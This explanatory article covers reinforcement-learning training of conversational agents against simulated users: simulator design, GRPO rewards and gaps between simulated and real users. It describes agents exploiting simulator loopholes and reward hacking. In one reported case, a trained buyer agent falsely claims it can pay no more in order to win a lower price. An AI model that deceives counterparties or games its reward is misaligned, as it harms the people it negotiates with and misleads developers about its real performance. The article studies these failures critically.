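# Training conversational agents against simulated users, and how agents exploit the simulator

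## What a simulated user is and why agents are trained against one

A user simulator, or simulated user, is a program that writes the user's side of a conversation with a computer system. Companies and researchers use one to build conversational agents, which haggle over prices, screen job applicants, book tickets or answer support questions. The agent talks with the simulator instead of a person, often for thousands of conversations, and its developers use the outcomes to train or test it. Both the simulator and the agent being trained, called the task agent, are now usually large language models.

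A sales bot has to practice negotiating to learn how, but practicing on a shop's own customers would be slow and would lose sales. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to play the customers instead. The task agent sells products from a catalogue of Amazon listings to three buyers at once, each played by a copy of a second model. In one sample conversation, the product is a stroller caddy with a list price of $34.99. The seller must not go below $18.75, which the buyers don't know, and the buyers have budgets of $17.64, $38.37 and $25.83, which the seller doesn't know. Only one buyer can afford the list price, and the seller has to work out which one from the bidding. It can send seven messages in total, with at most three to any one buyer. All three buyers open with bids of around $10. The seller answers the highest bidder with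 the full list price, and that buyer goes up to $18. The seller then tries the list price on another buyer.

The selling agent improves by reinforcement learning, which *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) describes as learning through trial and error. It isn't given a list of correct replies. The agent's *policy* is how it chooses the next message, given the conversation so far. In a language model, the numerical weights determine the policy. Each complete conversation between the agent and a simulated buyer is a *rollout*, and a program scores how well it went with a number called the *reward*. A sale at the list price gets a reward of 1, a sale at cost or no sale gets 0, and prices in between get a fraction. Breaking a rule, such as by offering to sell at a loss, gets −1. The training software then adjusts the weights to make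 choices from high-reward rollouts more likely in the next batch of conversations.

Developers can often score a conversation even when they don't know the correct response at each turn. In travel booking, as Schatzmann and colleagues point out, a developer can tell whether the caller ended up with a flight, but not which question would have been best to ask at each point.

In the stroller-caddy experiment, the seller learned to bargain from the score alone. At the start, it broke its own price floor in about one conversation in four, but after 12 updates it almost never did. After 72 updates, when training ended, its sales captured about 68% of the gap between cost and list price, up from roughly 5%, and 97% of them went to the buyer with the largest budget. The seller did this by quoting the list price to several buyers and seeing which ones raised their offers, a tactic nobody had programmed.

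Those early mistakes are one reason to train without real people. A shop that used the untrained seller with customers would have offered them goods at a loss a quarter of the time. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, list avoiding people's exposure to a half-trained model among the advantages of simulation. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, add that conversations with people are costly to collect and hard to reproduce or scale. Reproducibility matters because many current training methods compare several attempts at the same task, eight in the case of the stroller caddy, and a real customer won't haggle over the same item eight times from scratch.

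Recordings of old conversations do not solve the problem either, because a transcript has no reply to a message that differs from the one the user originally answered. Schatzmann and colleagues reported in 2006 that researchers were working with dialogue systems that had on the order of 10⁸⁷ possible states, while the available collections held around a thousand annotated dialogues. A simulator answers whatever the agent writes, including messages that no earlier system sent.

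### What each side knows

The simulator receives a role, a goal and some private facts. Liu and colleagues give their simulated buyers only a product and a budget. Suh and colleagues give their simulator a short statement of the user's goal, such as rewriting a text concisely, which they extract from a real conversation. *UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the fullest version, which has two parts. The *static profile* covers the user's background, personality, manner of speaking and life circumstances, which stay the same from one task to the next. The *dynamic profile* covers what is specific to the current conversation and changes during it, including the user's concerns, memory of the situation, and current levels of trust and patience.

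The task agent gets none of this. It has its own instructions, the results of any tools it uses, and the conversation. Phan and colleagues write the exchange as two random draws, here in slightly simplified notation:

yₜ ~ π(Hₜ)

xₜ₊₁ ~ u(c, Hₜ, yₜ)

H is the conversation so far, y the agent's message, x the user's next message, π the agent's policy and u the simulator. The context of the task is c, which for a simulated buyer would include the budget. It appears only in the simulator's line, so the agent has to infer it. During this kind of training, everything the agent learns about how users react comes from u.

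Developers therefore try to keep the private facts private. Liu and colleagues draw every buyer's opening bid at random from between 25 and 30% of the list price, whatever the budget, because an honest first bid would give the budget away. Their software also rejects any bid above the buyer's own limit and has the model try again. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reversed the roles in a companion work, *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a buyer against a simulated seller and blocked any reply in which the seller went below its own cost, reasoning that the buyer would otherwise learn to exploit "hallucinated" concessions. A program can make these checks by comparing two prices, but it is much harder to check whether a simulated customer gave in too soon.

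### Training, testing and studying people

Zhang and colleagues name three uses for simulated users: producing rollouts for training, testing agents, and analysing human behaviour. For the third use, Balog and Zhai (2025) explain in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* that a researcher can test a hypothesis about what users do and prefer by building a simulator whose workings are open to inspection and comparing its conversations with real ones.

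Developers can use a simulated user to test an agent without training it, by having the two talk and counting how often the agent succeeds. *Beyond the Resumé* (2026) presents an automatic job interviewer that continually updates its estimate of how well an applicant meets the job's criteria. Its developers tested it on simulated applicants generated from fixed profiles, and the final estimate matched the correct profile 76.1% of the time. With real applicants, they would not have had known profiles to check against. However, the figure measures accuracy only on simulated applicants, and real people may be harder to assess.

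Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, argue that a simulator that is good for training agents is not necessarily good for testing them. They say a training simulator should behave as much like real users as possible, while a testing simulator should predict how well an agent will do with real users. In their experiments, improving a simulator by one of these standards did not necessarily improve it by the other. Training also places a demand on a simulator that testing does not, because the agent keeps changing in response to the simulator's replies. Developers commonly use simulated tests to find out what training achieved, but a test with the same simulator will share its blind spots.

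### History: simulators before large language models

Simulated users are much older than chatbots built on language models. Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed a statistical one in 1997 for telephone systems that understood speech. It chose the caller's next move based only on the system's last move, using probabilities estimated from recorded dialogues. The caller's answers could therefore be incoherent. In an example from Schatzmann and colleagues, the caller is flying from New York and, one question later, to New York. Later designs gave the caller a fixed goal and then a simple memory.

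The agenda-based simulator, introduced in 2007, keeps a stack of things the user still has to say and works through it using hand-written rules. These rules keep the user consistent but, according to *MUSE* (2026), take a lot of work and do not carry over easily to new subjects. Li, Lipton and colleagues built a well-documented example for booking cinema tickets, described in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016). They drew the users' goals from 280 labelled dialogues. Each goal listed what the user already knew (the film, the day, the number of people) and what the user wanted to find out. The agent was not shown the goal, and succeeded only if it answered the user's questions and booked the right tickets before the turns ran out.

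Researchers in this period already distrusted their simulators. In their 2006 survey, Schatzmann and colleagues reported that learned strategies often did well "because they exploit deficiencies in the user model". Their example is a flight-booking system that asks for origin, destination, date, time, airline, and window or aisle seat all at once. The simulated caller answers all six questions. No simulator at the time modelled cooperativeness well, so systems were penalised too little for asking for more at once. Schatzmann and colleagues expected such strategies to do much worse with people, who are less likely to answer so many questions at once and whose longer answers a speech recogniser would more often get wrong. They did not test this on callers, but they did show that strategies learned with a poor simulator performed well against that same simulator and failed against better ones.

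Li and colleagues gave a similar warning ten years later about simulators learned from data. They wrote that an agent can pick up the simulator's "errors or loopholes", and that the agent's success rate will then be misleadingly high. The 2018 textbook *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* calls the gap between simulator and human the major limitation of this way of training.

### Role-playing and learned simulators

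Large language models removed the need for hand-written rules. A developer can now tell a general assistant model in a paragraph that it is a customer with a certain budget, and have a simulated user for almost any subject within an afternoon. This is a *role-playing simulator*, which is made by changing the model's instructions without changing its weights and requires no data from people. Suh and colleagues describe it as the dominant kind in the training of assistants. But its makers trained the underlying model to be helpful, which makes it poorly suited to playing a customer who is impatient, vague or unwilling to pay. Phan and colleagues see this as the reason such simulators tend to be too cooperative.

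A *learned simulator* is a model trained specifically to play the user. The simplest method is to train a model to predict the human's turns in a conversation instead of the chatbot's, as Suh and colleagues did with WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Phan and colleagues also start from human conversations. Zhang and colleagues instead use generated conversations in which the simulated user reasons before each reply, then train the simulator further with reinforcement learning. The buyers of the stroller caddy are also learned simulators, though unusual ones. Liu and colleagues trained them to bargain in their own interest because they did not want an opponent that was "naive or overly agreeable". This training makes the buyers tougher but does not by itself make them more like real shoppers.

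*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that simulate an agent's surroundings in text, describes the field as moving from role-playing towards learned simulators. The reason it gives also worried dialogue researchers in 2006. If the simulated user represents people poorly, the agent adapts to the simulator's quirks. Commercial agents face this problem too. Zhang and colleagues, who have used simulated users to train agents for sales negotiation and candidate screening, describe earlier simulators that drop their own conditions as soon as the agent responds negatively.

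Suppose a simulator of that kind had played the buyer with $38.37 to spend. A seller could have earned the full reward by finding out what the buyer needed and showing that the caddy was worth the money, or by only repeating the list price. Repeating the price is easier to learn, so an agent trained against a simulator that is easier to persuade than a person may learn to do that, even though a real customer could simply leave.

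## How a simulated conversation becomes a training update

In each training step, the software runs hundreds of conversations on a batch of tasks and turns each conversation into a score. It uses the scores to work out which of the agent's messages should become more likely, then makes a small change to the agent's weights. This process discards most of the detail in the conversations.

### Running the conversations

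The software first picks a task and a matching simulated user. Tasks for business agents can be elaborate. *VoiceAgentEval* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) has tasks, based on real calls, for agents that phone people on a company's behalf. The agent gets a role, a one-sentence goal, some facts about the person it is calling, a procedure with suggested wording, answers to common questions, an opening line, and rules for when to end the call as a success or a failure. The simulated person gets a background, a ranked list of concerns, some habits and moods, and reasons to hang up. The 30 scenarios cover six lines of business, and each comes with five kinds of person, from cooperative to resistant.

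On a sales call, the agent has to answer objections and overcome the customer's distrust of salespeople. On a recruitment call, it collects information about a candidate and judges their fit for a job, while the candidate also evaluates the employer. Xu and colleagues use these tasks to test agents, but training tasks have similar components.

The software then runs each task several times. Liu and colleagues trained a buyer against a simulated seller, using 64 products per step and eight negotiations for each product, or 512 conversations. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 128 tasks and eight conversations for each. The eight conversations for a task start from the same instructions but diverge because the models choose their words partly at random.

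The agent and simulator take turns, but the agent's turn can include more than a message. In *MUA-RL* (2025), the agent can look up or change records in a live database before it replies. Liu and colleagues have both sides write private reasoning, a public message and a formal action such as a bid. Their software removes the reasoning before passing the turn to the other side.

A conversation stops when a participant ends it or when it reaches a length limit. Liu and colleagues' negotiations end with a deal, with either side quitting, or after six rounds. Suh and colleagues' simulator can end the conversation by writing a special marker. Otherwise, the software stops it after five exchanges. In their data, 91% of the human conversations fit within that limit.

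### The user as the environment

Reinforcement learning theory separates an agent, which acts, from an environment, which responds. The rule that takes the environment from one situation to the next is its *transition function*. For a robot arm, this rule is given by physics. For a conversational agent, the situation at turn t is the history Hₜ, the action is the message yₜ, and the next situation is Hₜ with yₜ and the user's reply added. Once the agent has written its message, only the reply is undetermined, so Suh and colleagues call the user "the environment's transition function". The survey by Li and colleagues makes the same connection by putting models that predict a user's reply in the same class as models that predict the next web page or the output of a command.

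If the agent uses no tools, the probability of a whole rollout τ, given the first user message, is a product with two factors per turn:

P(τ) = ∏ₜ π(yₜ | Hₜ) · u(xₜ₊₁ | c, Hₜ, yₜ)

As before, π is the agent's policy, u the simulator, x the user's message and c the private context. Training tries to raise the average reward over such rollouts, and it can do so only by changing π, because in most systems the simulator's weights are frozen. The direction in which to change the agent's weights depends on the gradient of log P(τ). The simulator's factors do not depend on those weights, so they drop out:

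∇ log P(τ) = Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | Hₜ)

This is why the software updates the agent only on the tokens (words or parts of words) that the agent wrote. Phan and colleagues keep user messages and tool results in the history the agent reads, but leave them out of the training loss. One mode of *SimRec* (2026), a system for training recommendation agents, is an exception. In that mode, a single model plays both the agent and the user, and learns from both parts with the goal of making successful recommendations. Training therefore also pushes the simulated user towards replies that make recommendations succeed, which real shoppers have no reason to give.

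The simulator still affects which conversations happen and how much reward they earn. But the algorithm doesn't evaluate u or compare it with people, so a reply that no real customer would give influences training as much as a typical one.

### What the reward measures

The rewards in these systems come from a database, an agreed price, a model acting as judge, or the simulated user. They differ in how much of the conversation they depend on and in how much the agent can raise them by influencing the simulator.

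A database check scores only the result of a conversation. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains customer-service agents for airlines and shops this way, with a reward of 1 if the records end up in the correct state and 0 otherwise. *SimRec* likewise checks the recommended item against a list of acceptable ones that the simulated user never receives, so the agent earns nothing when the user accepts a wrong item. Flattering or pressuring the user into a false yes therefore doesn't raise the reward. But an agent can still benefit from a simulator that leaks information. If the simulated caller volunteers every detail of a booking before the agent asks, the records still come out right, and the agent gets the full reward without having learned to ask.

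When the outcome is a price, a program can calculate the reward. Liu and colleagues score their buyer by its share of the available gain:

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

Here B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the agreed price. The buyer earns 0 by paying exactly the budget or walking away, and 1 by pushing the seller down to cost. If the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, any deal gives a negative reward, so walking away is the buyer's best option. Bidding over budget ends the conversation with a reward of −1. The calculation is exact, but it uses only these three numbers and not the wording of the conversation.

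A judge model does read the words. Suh and colleagues have two judges score the whole conversation from 0 to 10, then average the scores. The judges are also given the user's underlying goal, which the assistant doesn't see. In *STRETCH the Boundaries*, Yu, Lee and Feng (2026) have a judge score negotiations on whether the deal succeeded and whether the agent's strategy was consistent. In their tests of telephone agents, Xu and colleagues break the company's procedure into steps and have a model check which steps the agent completed, taking into account which ones depend on others.

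A judge could in principle give a low score to a seller that bullied its customer, but its only evidence is the transcript. If a simulated job candidate invents a qualification and the agent records it, a checklist of completed steps will not show the problem. Judges also favor certain kinds of responses, which an agent can learn to produce, so Suh and colleagues evaluate the trained assistants with a different set of judges.

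The simulated user can also supply the reward directly. In one *UserRL* training environment, the user starts out strongly agreeing with a controversial statement, and the agent has to argue against it. After each argument, a single call to the user model returns a reply, some private reasoning and a new position on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The reward is the number of steps moved divided by six, so bringing the user to neutral earns 0.5. The instructions tell the user model to point out logical fallacies and allow it to change position when it meets compelling evidence, but nothing else checks whether the evidence was compelling. Of the four sources, this one leaves the agent most exposed to a simulator that is too easily persuaded, because the same model judges the arguments and sets the reward.

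### Comparing rollouts with GRPO

A reward of 20 means little until the software knows what else was possible on the same task. Some methods train an additional model to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which most of the systems in this section use, compares each rollout with the others in its group instead. The result of the comparison is the *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

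Suppose a seller's product costs it 60, the reward is the profit, and the software runs four conversations with the same simulated buyer.

| Rollout | Outcome | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no sale | 0 | −1.51 |
| 2 | sale at 80 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | sale at 80 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | sale at 95 | 35 | 1.31 |

The mean reward is 18.75 and the standard deviation is about 12.4. Training will make the seller's messages in rollout 4 considerably more likely and those in rollout 1 less likely. It will hardly change the likelihood of the seller's messages in the two rollouts that ended in a sale at 80.

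The calculation does not take into account why the buyer accepted 95. The advantage is 1.31 whether the seller found out what the buyer needed and showed that the product met it, or wrote "95 is my final price" three times and the simulated buyer gave in.

The sale at 95 also lowers the advantages of the other two sales. If rollout 4 had ended at 80 as well, the mean reward would have been 15 and those two sales would each have had an advantage of 0.58 instead of 0.10. Training therefore reinforces an honest sale much less when the simulator overpays in another rollout in the group. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. With rewards of 20, 20, 20 and 21, one extra unit of profit gives the last rollout an advantage of 1.73, which is more than the sale at 95 received.

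When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero, as Zhao and colleagues point out, so the agent learns nothing from the task. Tasks that are far too easy or far too hard therefore waste computing time. Yu and colleagues have their model both write and solve its tasks, and reward it most for writing tasks that it solves half the time, where the outcomes vary most.

The last part of the step changes the weights. For each token the agent wrote, the software calculates a ratio ρ, the token's probability under the weights being adjusted divided by its probability when the agent wrote it. Training then raises the average of

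min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

over all the agent's tokens. The function clip keeps ρ within a narrow band around 1. If ε is 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops earning anything further once its probability has risen by 20%, which prevents a single lucky conversation from changing the agent too much.

Many versions also include a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the agent as it was before this stage of training. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) includes this penalty, though it uses GRPO to train the simulator rather than the agent. Liu and colleagues set it to zero, and Qian and colleagues drop it to encourage exploration. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective keeps the agent to its original way of talking if another way gets a higher reward.

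### A buyer trained on price alone

Liu and colleagues' buyer shows how much this procedure can produce when the reward depends almost entirely on price. The buyer and seller were copies of the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and only the buyer's weights changed. Training took 60 updates on 802 products.

At first, the buyer opened with bids close to its budget. Over the first dozen updates its opening bids fell steeply, since cheaper deals earned more reward. Between updates 12 and 20 they were so low that the seller often walked away, and the reward stalled. The buyer then raised its opening bids a little, and the deal rate recovered. From about update 30 it opened low again, but about 90% of the negotiations in which a deal was possible still ended in one, after longer conversations. Liu and colleagues attribute this to better persuasion.

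The paper includes two negotiations over the same bottle of cologne, which has a list price of $70 and costs the seller $23.24. The buyer's budget is $56. Before training, the buyer offered $50, then said that $56 was its maximum, and paid $56. After training, it offered $10, then $25, and then $30, saying "I can go no higher." The seller accepted. The reward formula gives the $56 deal a score of 0 and the $30 deal a score of about 0.79. The buyer's claim was false, since its budget allowed another $26, but the reward does not penalize false statements.

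Against the seller model from training, the buyer's average reward on 128 products it had not trained on was 0.77, compared with 0.01 before training and 0.40 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in its high-reasoning mode. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer's reward fell to 0.41, and it closed deals in 75% of cases instead of 92%. Much of that drop probably comes from facing a tougher seller, because GPT-5.4's own reward as a buyer fell by a slightly larger share, from 0.40 to 0.18. The trained buyer therefore seems to have learned tactics that work on more than one language model, rather than mainly the weaknesses of one seller.

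Liu and colleagues also tested the buyer against difficult sellers, which they made by adding a short paragraph to the original seller's instructions. One seller begged desperately at every turn, one insulted and threatened the buyer, and one refused almost every offer.

| Seller | Reward before training | Reward after training | Deals after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begging | −0.02 | 0.70 | 77% |
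| Insulting | −0.16 | 0.50 | 73% |
| Unyielding | −0.37 | 0.12 | 40% |

The trained buyer also did better than GPT-5.4 against all three sellers. The size of its lead is uncertain for the insulting and unyielding sellers, because the paper gives two different sets of GPT-5.4 results for them. With the insulting seller, for example, GPT-5.4's reward is 0.13 in one place and 0.23 in another.

These results are encouraging for a company that wants a buyer no one can persuade to overpay. They are weaker evidence of how people would respond. A model instructed to beg still accepted very low prices, but a person who needed the money might have ended the conversation or remembered it the next time.

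### Crediting single turns

In all of these negotiations, the opening bid, a clumsy remark in the middle and the closing offer receive the same advantage. Zhao and colleagues describe the same problem in customer service, where a useful question, a mistake and the later repair of that mistake get equal credit if the task succeeds. With enough rollouts, these errors in credit average out, because useful questions turn up more often in successful conversations. But that is slow, and until then the agent also learns whatever else happened to be in the successful conversations.

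Comparing what different rollouts did from the same state would help assign credit to individual turns. Positions recur in board games, but two free-text conversations almost never reach the same state. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) instead has the agent keep a hidden note of what the task needs, what is still missing and how it is trying to fill the gap. The software groups turns from different rollouts whose notes match, and credits each turn for how well its conversation went compared with the rest of the group.

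Zhao and colleagues score what the agent does by how the simulated user replies next. Their simulator labels each of its replies with a strategy, which is hidden from the agent. The score is +1 if the user confirms something, closes the conversation or reveals a requested detail, −1 if the user asks for clarification, challenges a solution or changes the goal, and 0 if the reply is vague. The software compares these scores across rollouts at the same point in the conversation and adds the result, at a reduced weight, to the advantage from the database check.

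They compared this with ordinary GRPO on nine sets of customer-service tasks. The average success rate rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Most of the gain came in telecom support, which was not among the training tasks. When they assigned the plus and minus signs at random, the smaller model's gain in telecom disappeared, so the content of the reactions seems to matter. The success rates are based on the final state of the records, so the agents were not merely getting friendlier replies.

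Still, the method rewards an agent when the user agrees with it and penalizes it when the user challenges it, even if the challenge is justified. Zhao and colleagues cap the weight of the user's reactions at half that of the outcome, and say this reduces the risk of reward hacking but doesn't remove it.

Phan and colleagues also use the simulator's private thoughts. After a conversation, a coaching model reads the agent's message, the simulator's unspoken thought and its next reply, then writes a short note on how the message could have been better. A copy of the agent rescores the original message given the note, and training gives more weight to the tokens that the note makes more likely. Across nine simulators not used in training, this raised the average score from 29.5 to 31.1. Because a model generates the thoughts, the coaching is limited by how accurately they reflect what real users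 think.

Qian and colleagues varied the credit scheme more systematically. They built eight environments, including travel booking, guessing games and the persuasion task, and used five of them for training. Most give small rewards during the conversation. Training collapsed when they used those rewards unchanged, because most turns earn nothing and the agent learned to avoid them. For example, a clarifying question in a guessing game scores zero, although it narrows down the answer. Giving every turn in a conversation equal credit and discounting later rewards worked better. The discount made the same progress worth more if the agent made it sooner. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this gave an average score of 0.57, against 0.51 when they added up the rewards without discounting. How they scored the whole conversation mattered more than how they divided the credit among turns.

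The untrained 14-billion-parameter model from the same family averaged 0.30, and GPT-4o averaged 0.44. The gains were uneven across tasks. In travel booking, the trained model scored 0.57 and the untrained model scored 0.19. In the persuasion task, where the simulated user sets the reward, both scored 0.53.

Qian and colleagues also replaced the simulated user with people in two of the guessing games, and the trained model did better with them. In one game, where the model has to guess what the user is thinking of, its score rose from 0.56 to 0.78. The people treated the game as cooperative and gave fuller hints than the simulator, which answered briefly. Such tests with humans are rare, and this one is reassuring for games in which both sides want the same outcome. But nobody has a reason to resist in a guessing game, so the test doesn't show how the persuasive agent would have done with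 people.

### Two rewards in one sales agent

Companies usually want several things from an agent, some of which can be judged in every message and others only at the end of the conversation. In *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) trained a telephone sales agent for the Chinese delivery company Meituan with both per-turn and end-of-call rewards. After every turn, fixed rules give a higher reward for a reply of about 30 tokens and subtract 2 points for faults such as heavy repetition. At the end of the call, a judge model decides whether the customer intends to buy, and the agent loses points for false promises and prohibited terms.

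Adding the two rewards together is a problem when one varies much more than the other. Suppose the end-of-call reward has a standard deviation of 10 and the turn rewards have a standard deviation of 1. Normalising the sum shrinks a typical difference in turn quality to about a tenth of its size, so the agent barely learns from it. Yang and colleagues therefore calculate and normalise a separate advantage for each reward before adding the advantages together. They use PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, with two additional outputs that predict the two kinds of reward.

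They fine-tuned their simulated customers on 10,000 samples from live operation and gave them personas such as "price-sensitive" and "skeptical". The agent made a sale in 24.4% of calls with these customers, compared with 22.9% for GRPO and 22.2% before reinforcement learning. It also repeated itself much less from one turn to the next. The separate normalisation accounts for only a small part of the extra sales, since the agent still reached 24.1% without it. Training on whole conversations mattered more, as a version trained on single replies made a sale in only 21.6% of calls.

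A gain of one or two percentage points could be worth a lot to a company that makes many calls, provided real customers respond as the simulated ones do. Yang and colleagues found that simulated conversion rates correlated with real ones at 0.97 across 50 combinations of product category and persona, a strong result that few developers of simulators come close to reporting. It shows that the simulator can distinguish products that sell easily from products that don't, but not that it can predict how customers will react to an agent whose behaviour has changed. The conversion rates for the trained agent all come from simulated calls.

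## How language models playing users differ from real people

A role-playing simulator is a chatbot trained to give complete and agreeable answers, and this training makes it harder to imitate real users. Real users leave out details, type as little as they can, change their minds, and often stop replying once they have what they want.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested how well chatbots imitate human users. In one test, a model plays a user who has just asked a multiple-choice question. The assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. Someone who wanted to know the answer couldn't supply it, but GPT-4o did so in 61% of 2,000 trials, returning to the assistant's role. In a second test, the assistant fails to answer the user's question and offers to help with something else. GPT-4o abandoned its original question in 29% of cases. It also almost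 never ended a conversation at the point where the real user had.

Naous and colleagues tested whether assistant training was the cause by training simulators to predict the user's side of about 344,000 WildChat conversations. Some simulators started from a base model, which had only learned to continue text, and others started from the chatbot version of the same model. With the same training data, the simulators built from base models became better at predicting what people wrote than those built from chatbots.

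Assistant training can make a simulated user too critical as well as too easy to please. Phan and colleagues describe a real conversation in which a chatbot told an English learner that it had corrected some missing commas, when it had added none. The learner thanked it and carried on chatting. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each asked to write the learner's next message, all challenged the mistake instead, as a good assistant would.

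### The same tasks with people and with simulators

The most direct comparisons use τ-bench, a set of 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. A program checks whether the agent left the company's records in the correct state. A language model normally plays the customer, but in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the model with 451 adults in the United States. Each received written instructions, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2. Three people did each task, and then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

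The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, completing 77.8% with the easiest of them. Zhou and colleagues describe such simulators as an "easy mode". Real customers may be even harder for the agent than the participants, who were acting and had no trip or money at stake. An automatic quality check also removed participants who seemed not to follow their instructions, which may have excluded some of the most impatient.

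Phan and colleagues report a larger gap with newer models. Their agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in 82.4 to 84.4% when three frontier models played the customer. With two small Qwen models that had not been trained to play users, success fell to about 48%. However, the result with people is identical to the one in the earlier study, which used GPT-5.2 as the agent, whereas Phan and colleagues say they used GPT-5.5. If they reused the earlier human conversations, part of the 20-point gap comes from a better agent. The 14-point gap in the earlier study is more reliable evidence because that study used the same agent with people and simulated customers.

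These percentages reflect a program's scoring and don't measure customer satisfaction. In a survey after the conversations, participants considered 70.6% of the conversations the program scored as failures to be successful, and a third of those it scored as successes to be failed or only partly successful. The same program scored conversations with people and with simulators, though, so its faults don't explain the gap between the two.

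A second human study found a less uniform pattern. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave 18 of the shop tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with GPT-4o as the agent. They had chosen the tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. With the American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer, but in only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs.

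So the simulator made some tasks look too hard and others too easy. The method partly explains why some looked too hard, since a task with no successes in five runs can only look easier when someone tries it again. Chance is a less obvious explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%.

The choice of simulator also affects the agent's measured success rate. When Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent fixed but changed the simulated customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, the success rate across all 115 shop tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer who changed both the agent and the simulator at once could mistake the increase for an improvement in the agent.

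### Whether stronger models are closer to people

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into an index from 0 to 100. It averages six scores, for communication style, the way users give out information, clarification, reactions to errors, the agent's success rates, and ratings of the agent. To score a behaviour, they compare how often it occurs with the simulator (M) and with people (H):

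score = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. A score of 100 would mean the two rates were equal.

Separate groups of participants scored 92.7 on the index when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably closer to people. OpenAI's models improved from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but Google's fell from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 66.0.

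Phan and colleagues later tested newer models on a version of the index without the ratings. GPT-5.5 scored 76.7 and Claude Opus 5 scored 69.3, compared with 91.8 for people.

Naous and colleagues go further and argue that better assistants make worse simulators. In the multiple-choice test, GPT-4o gave away the answer three times as often as the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A simulator built on an 8-billion-parameter chatbot also predicted people's messages less well than one built on a 1-billion-parameter chatbot. But the larger of two Llama chatbots was better at keeping to its original question, doing so in 78% of cases, compared with 55% for the smaller one. The evidence supports the weaker claim that skill as an assistant is a poor guide to skill at playing a user.

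In these comparisons, simulated users are often too cooperative, too predictable, and too likely to forget their own interests. A single simulator can have all three faults, but each gives an agent something different to exploit.

### Too cooperative

In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the person playing the customer typed only a name and a ZIP code. The agent failed to find the account, so the person had to try again, and the conversation took eight customer messages. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered the same request in full sentences and finished in three messages. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

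In another task, the agent looked up the wrong flight booking. The human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised, asked for help finding the right trip, and told the agent to add three bags to a booking the agent had just said was for a different route.

Zhou and colleagues found phrases that signal a change of approach, such as "let's try", in 19.1% of GPT-4o's messages and 8.4% of people's. They counted these phrases by matching words in every message, so some of the changes had nothing to do with an agent's error.

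Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers were polite in 39.2% of their messages, about twice the rate for people. The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers to see who was responsible. People alone caused 62.2% of the failures in their conversations, often by misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it, while simulated customers alone caused 40.0% of theirs. An agent trained only with simulated customers therefore gets less practice at noticing and repairing a customer's mistake.

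Models also rate agents higher than people do. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the human participants and scored the agent's human-likeness higher by more than half the length of the scale. If training uses such ratings as the reward, the agent can get a high score for conversations that people find robotic.

These studies mostly concern conversations in which the customer and the company want the same outcome. They show that simulators make an agent's work easier by volunteering information and tolerating errors. They do not show how readily the same models, playing buyers, would give in to a seller whose interests conflict with the buyer's.

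### Too predictable

Customers differ from one another, but developers often use a single model to play all of them. Naous and colleagues compared the vocabulary of opening messages, giving higher scores when messages shared fewer words. People scored 94 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 74. In simulated conversations about mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o's conversation lengths ranged only from 4.0 to 5.4 turns, while those of UserLM-8b, the simulator they trained on human conversations, ranged from 2.1 to 6.7. If every simulated customer gives out information in the same order and at the same pace, an agent can do well by learning one routine.

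A uniform simulator also represents some people better than others. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average difference between simulated and human success rates was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

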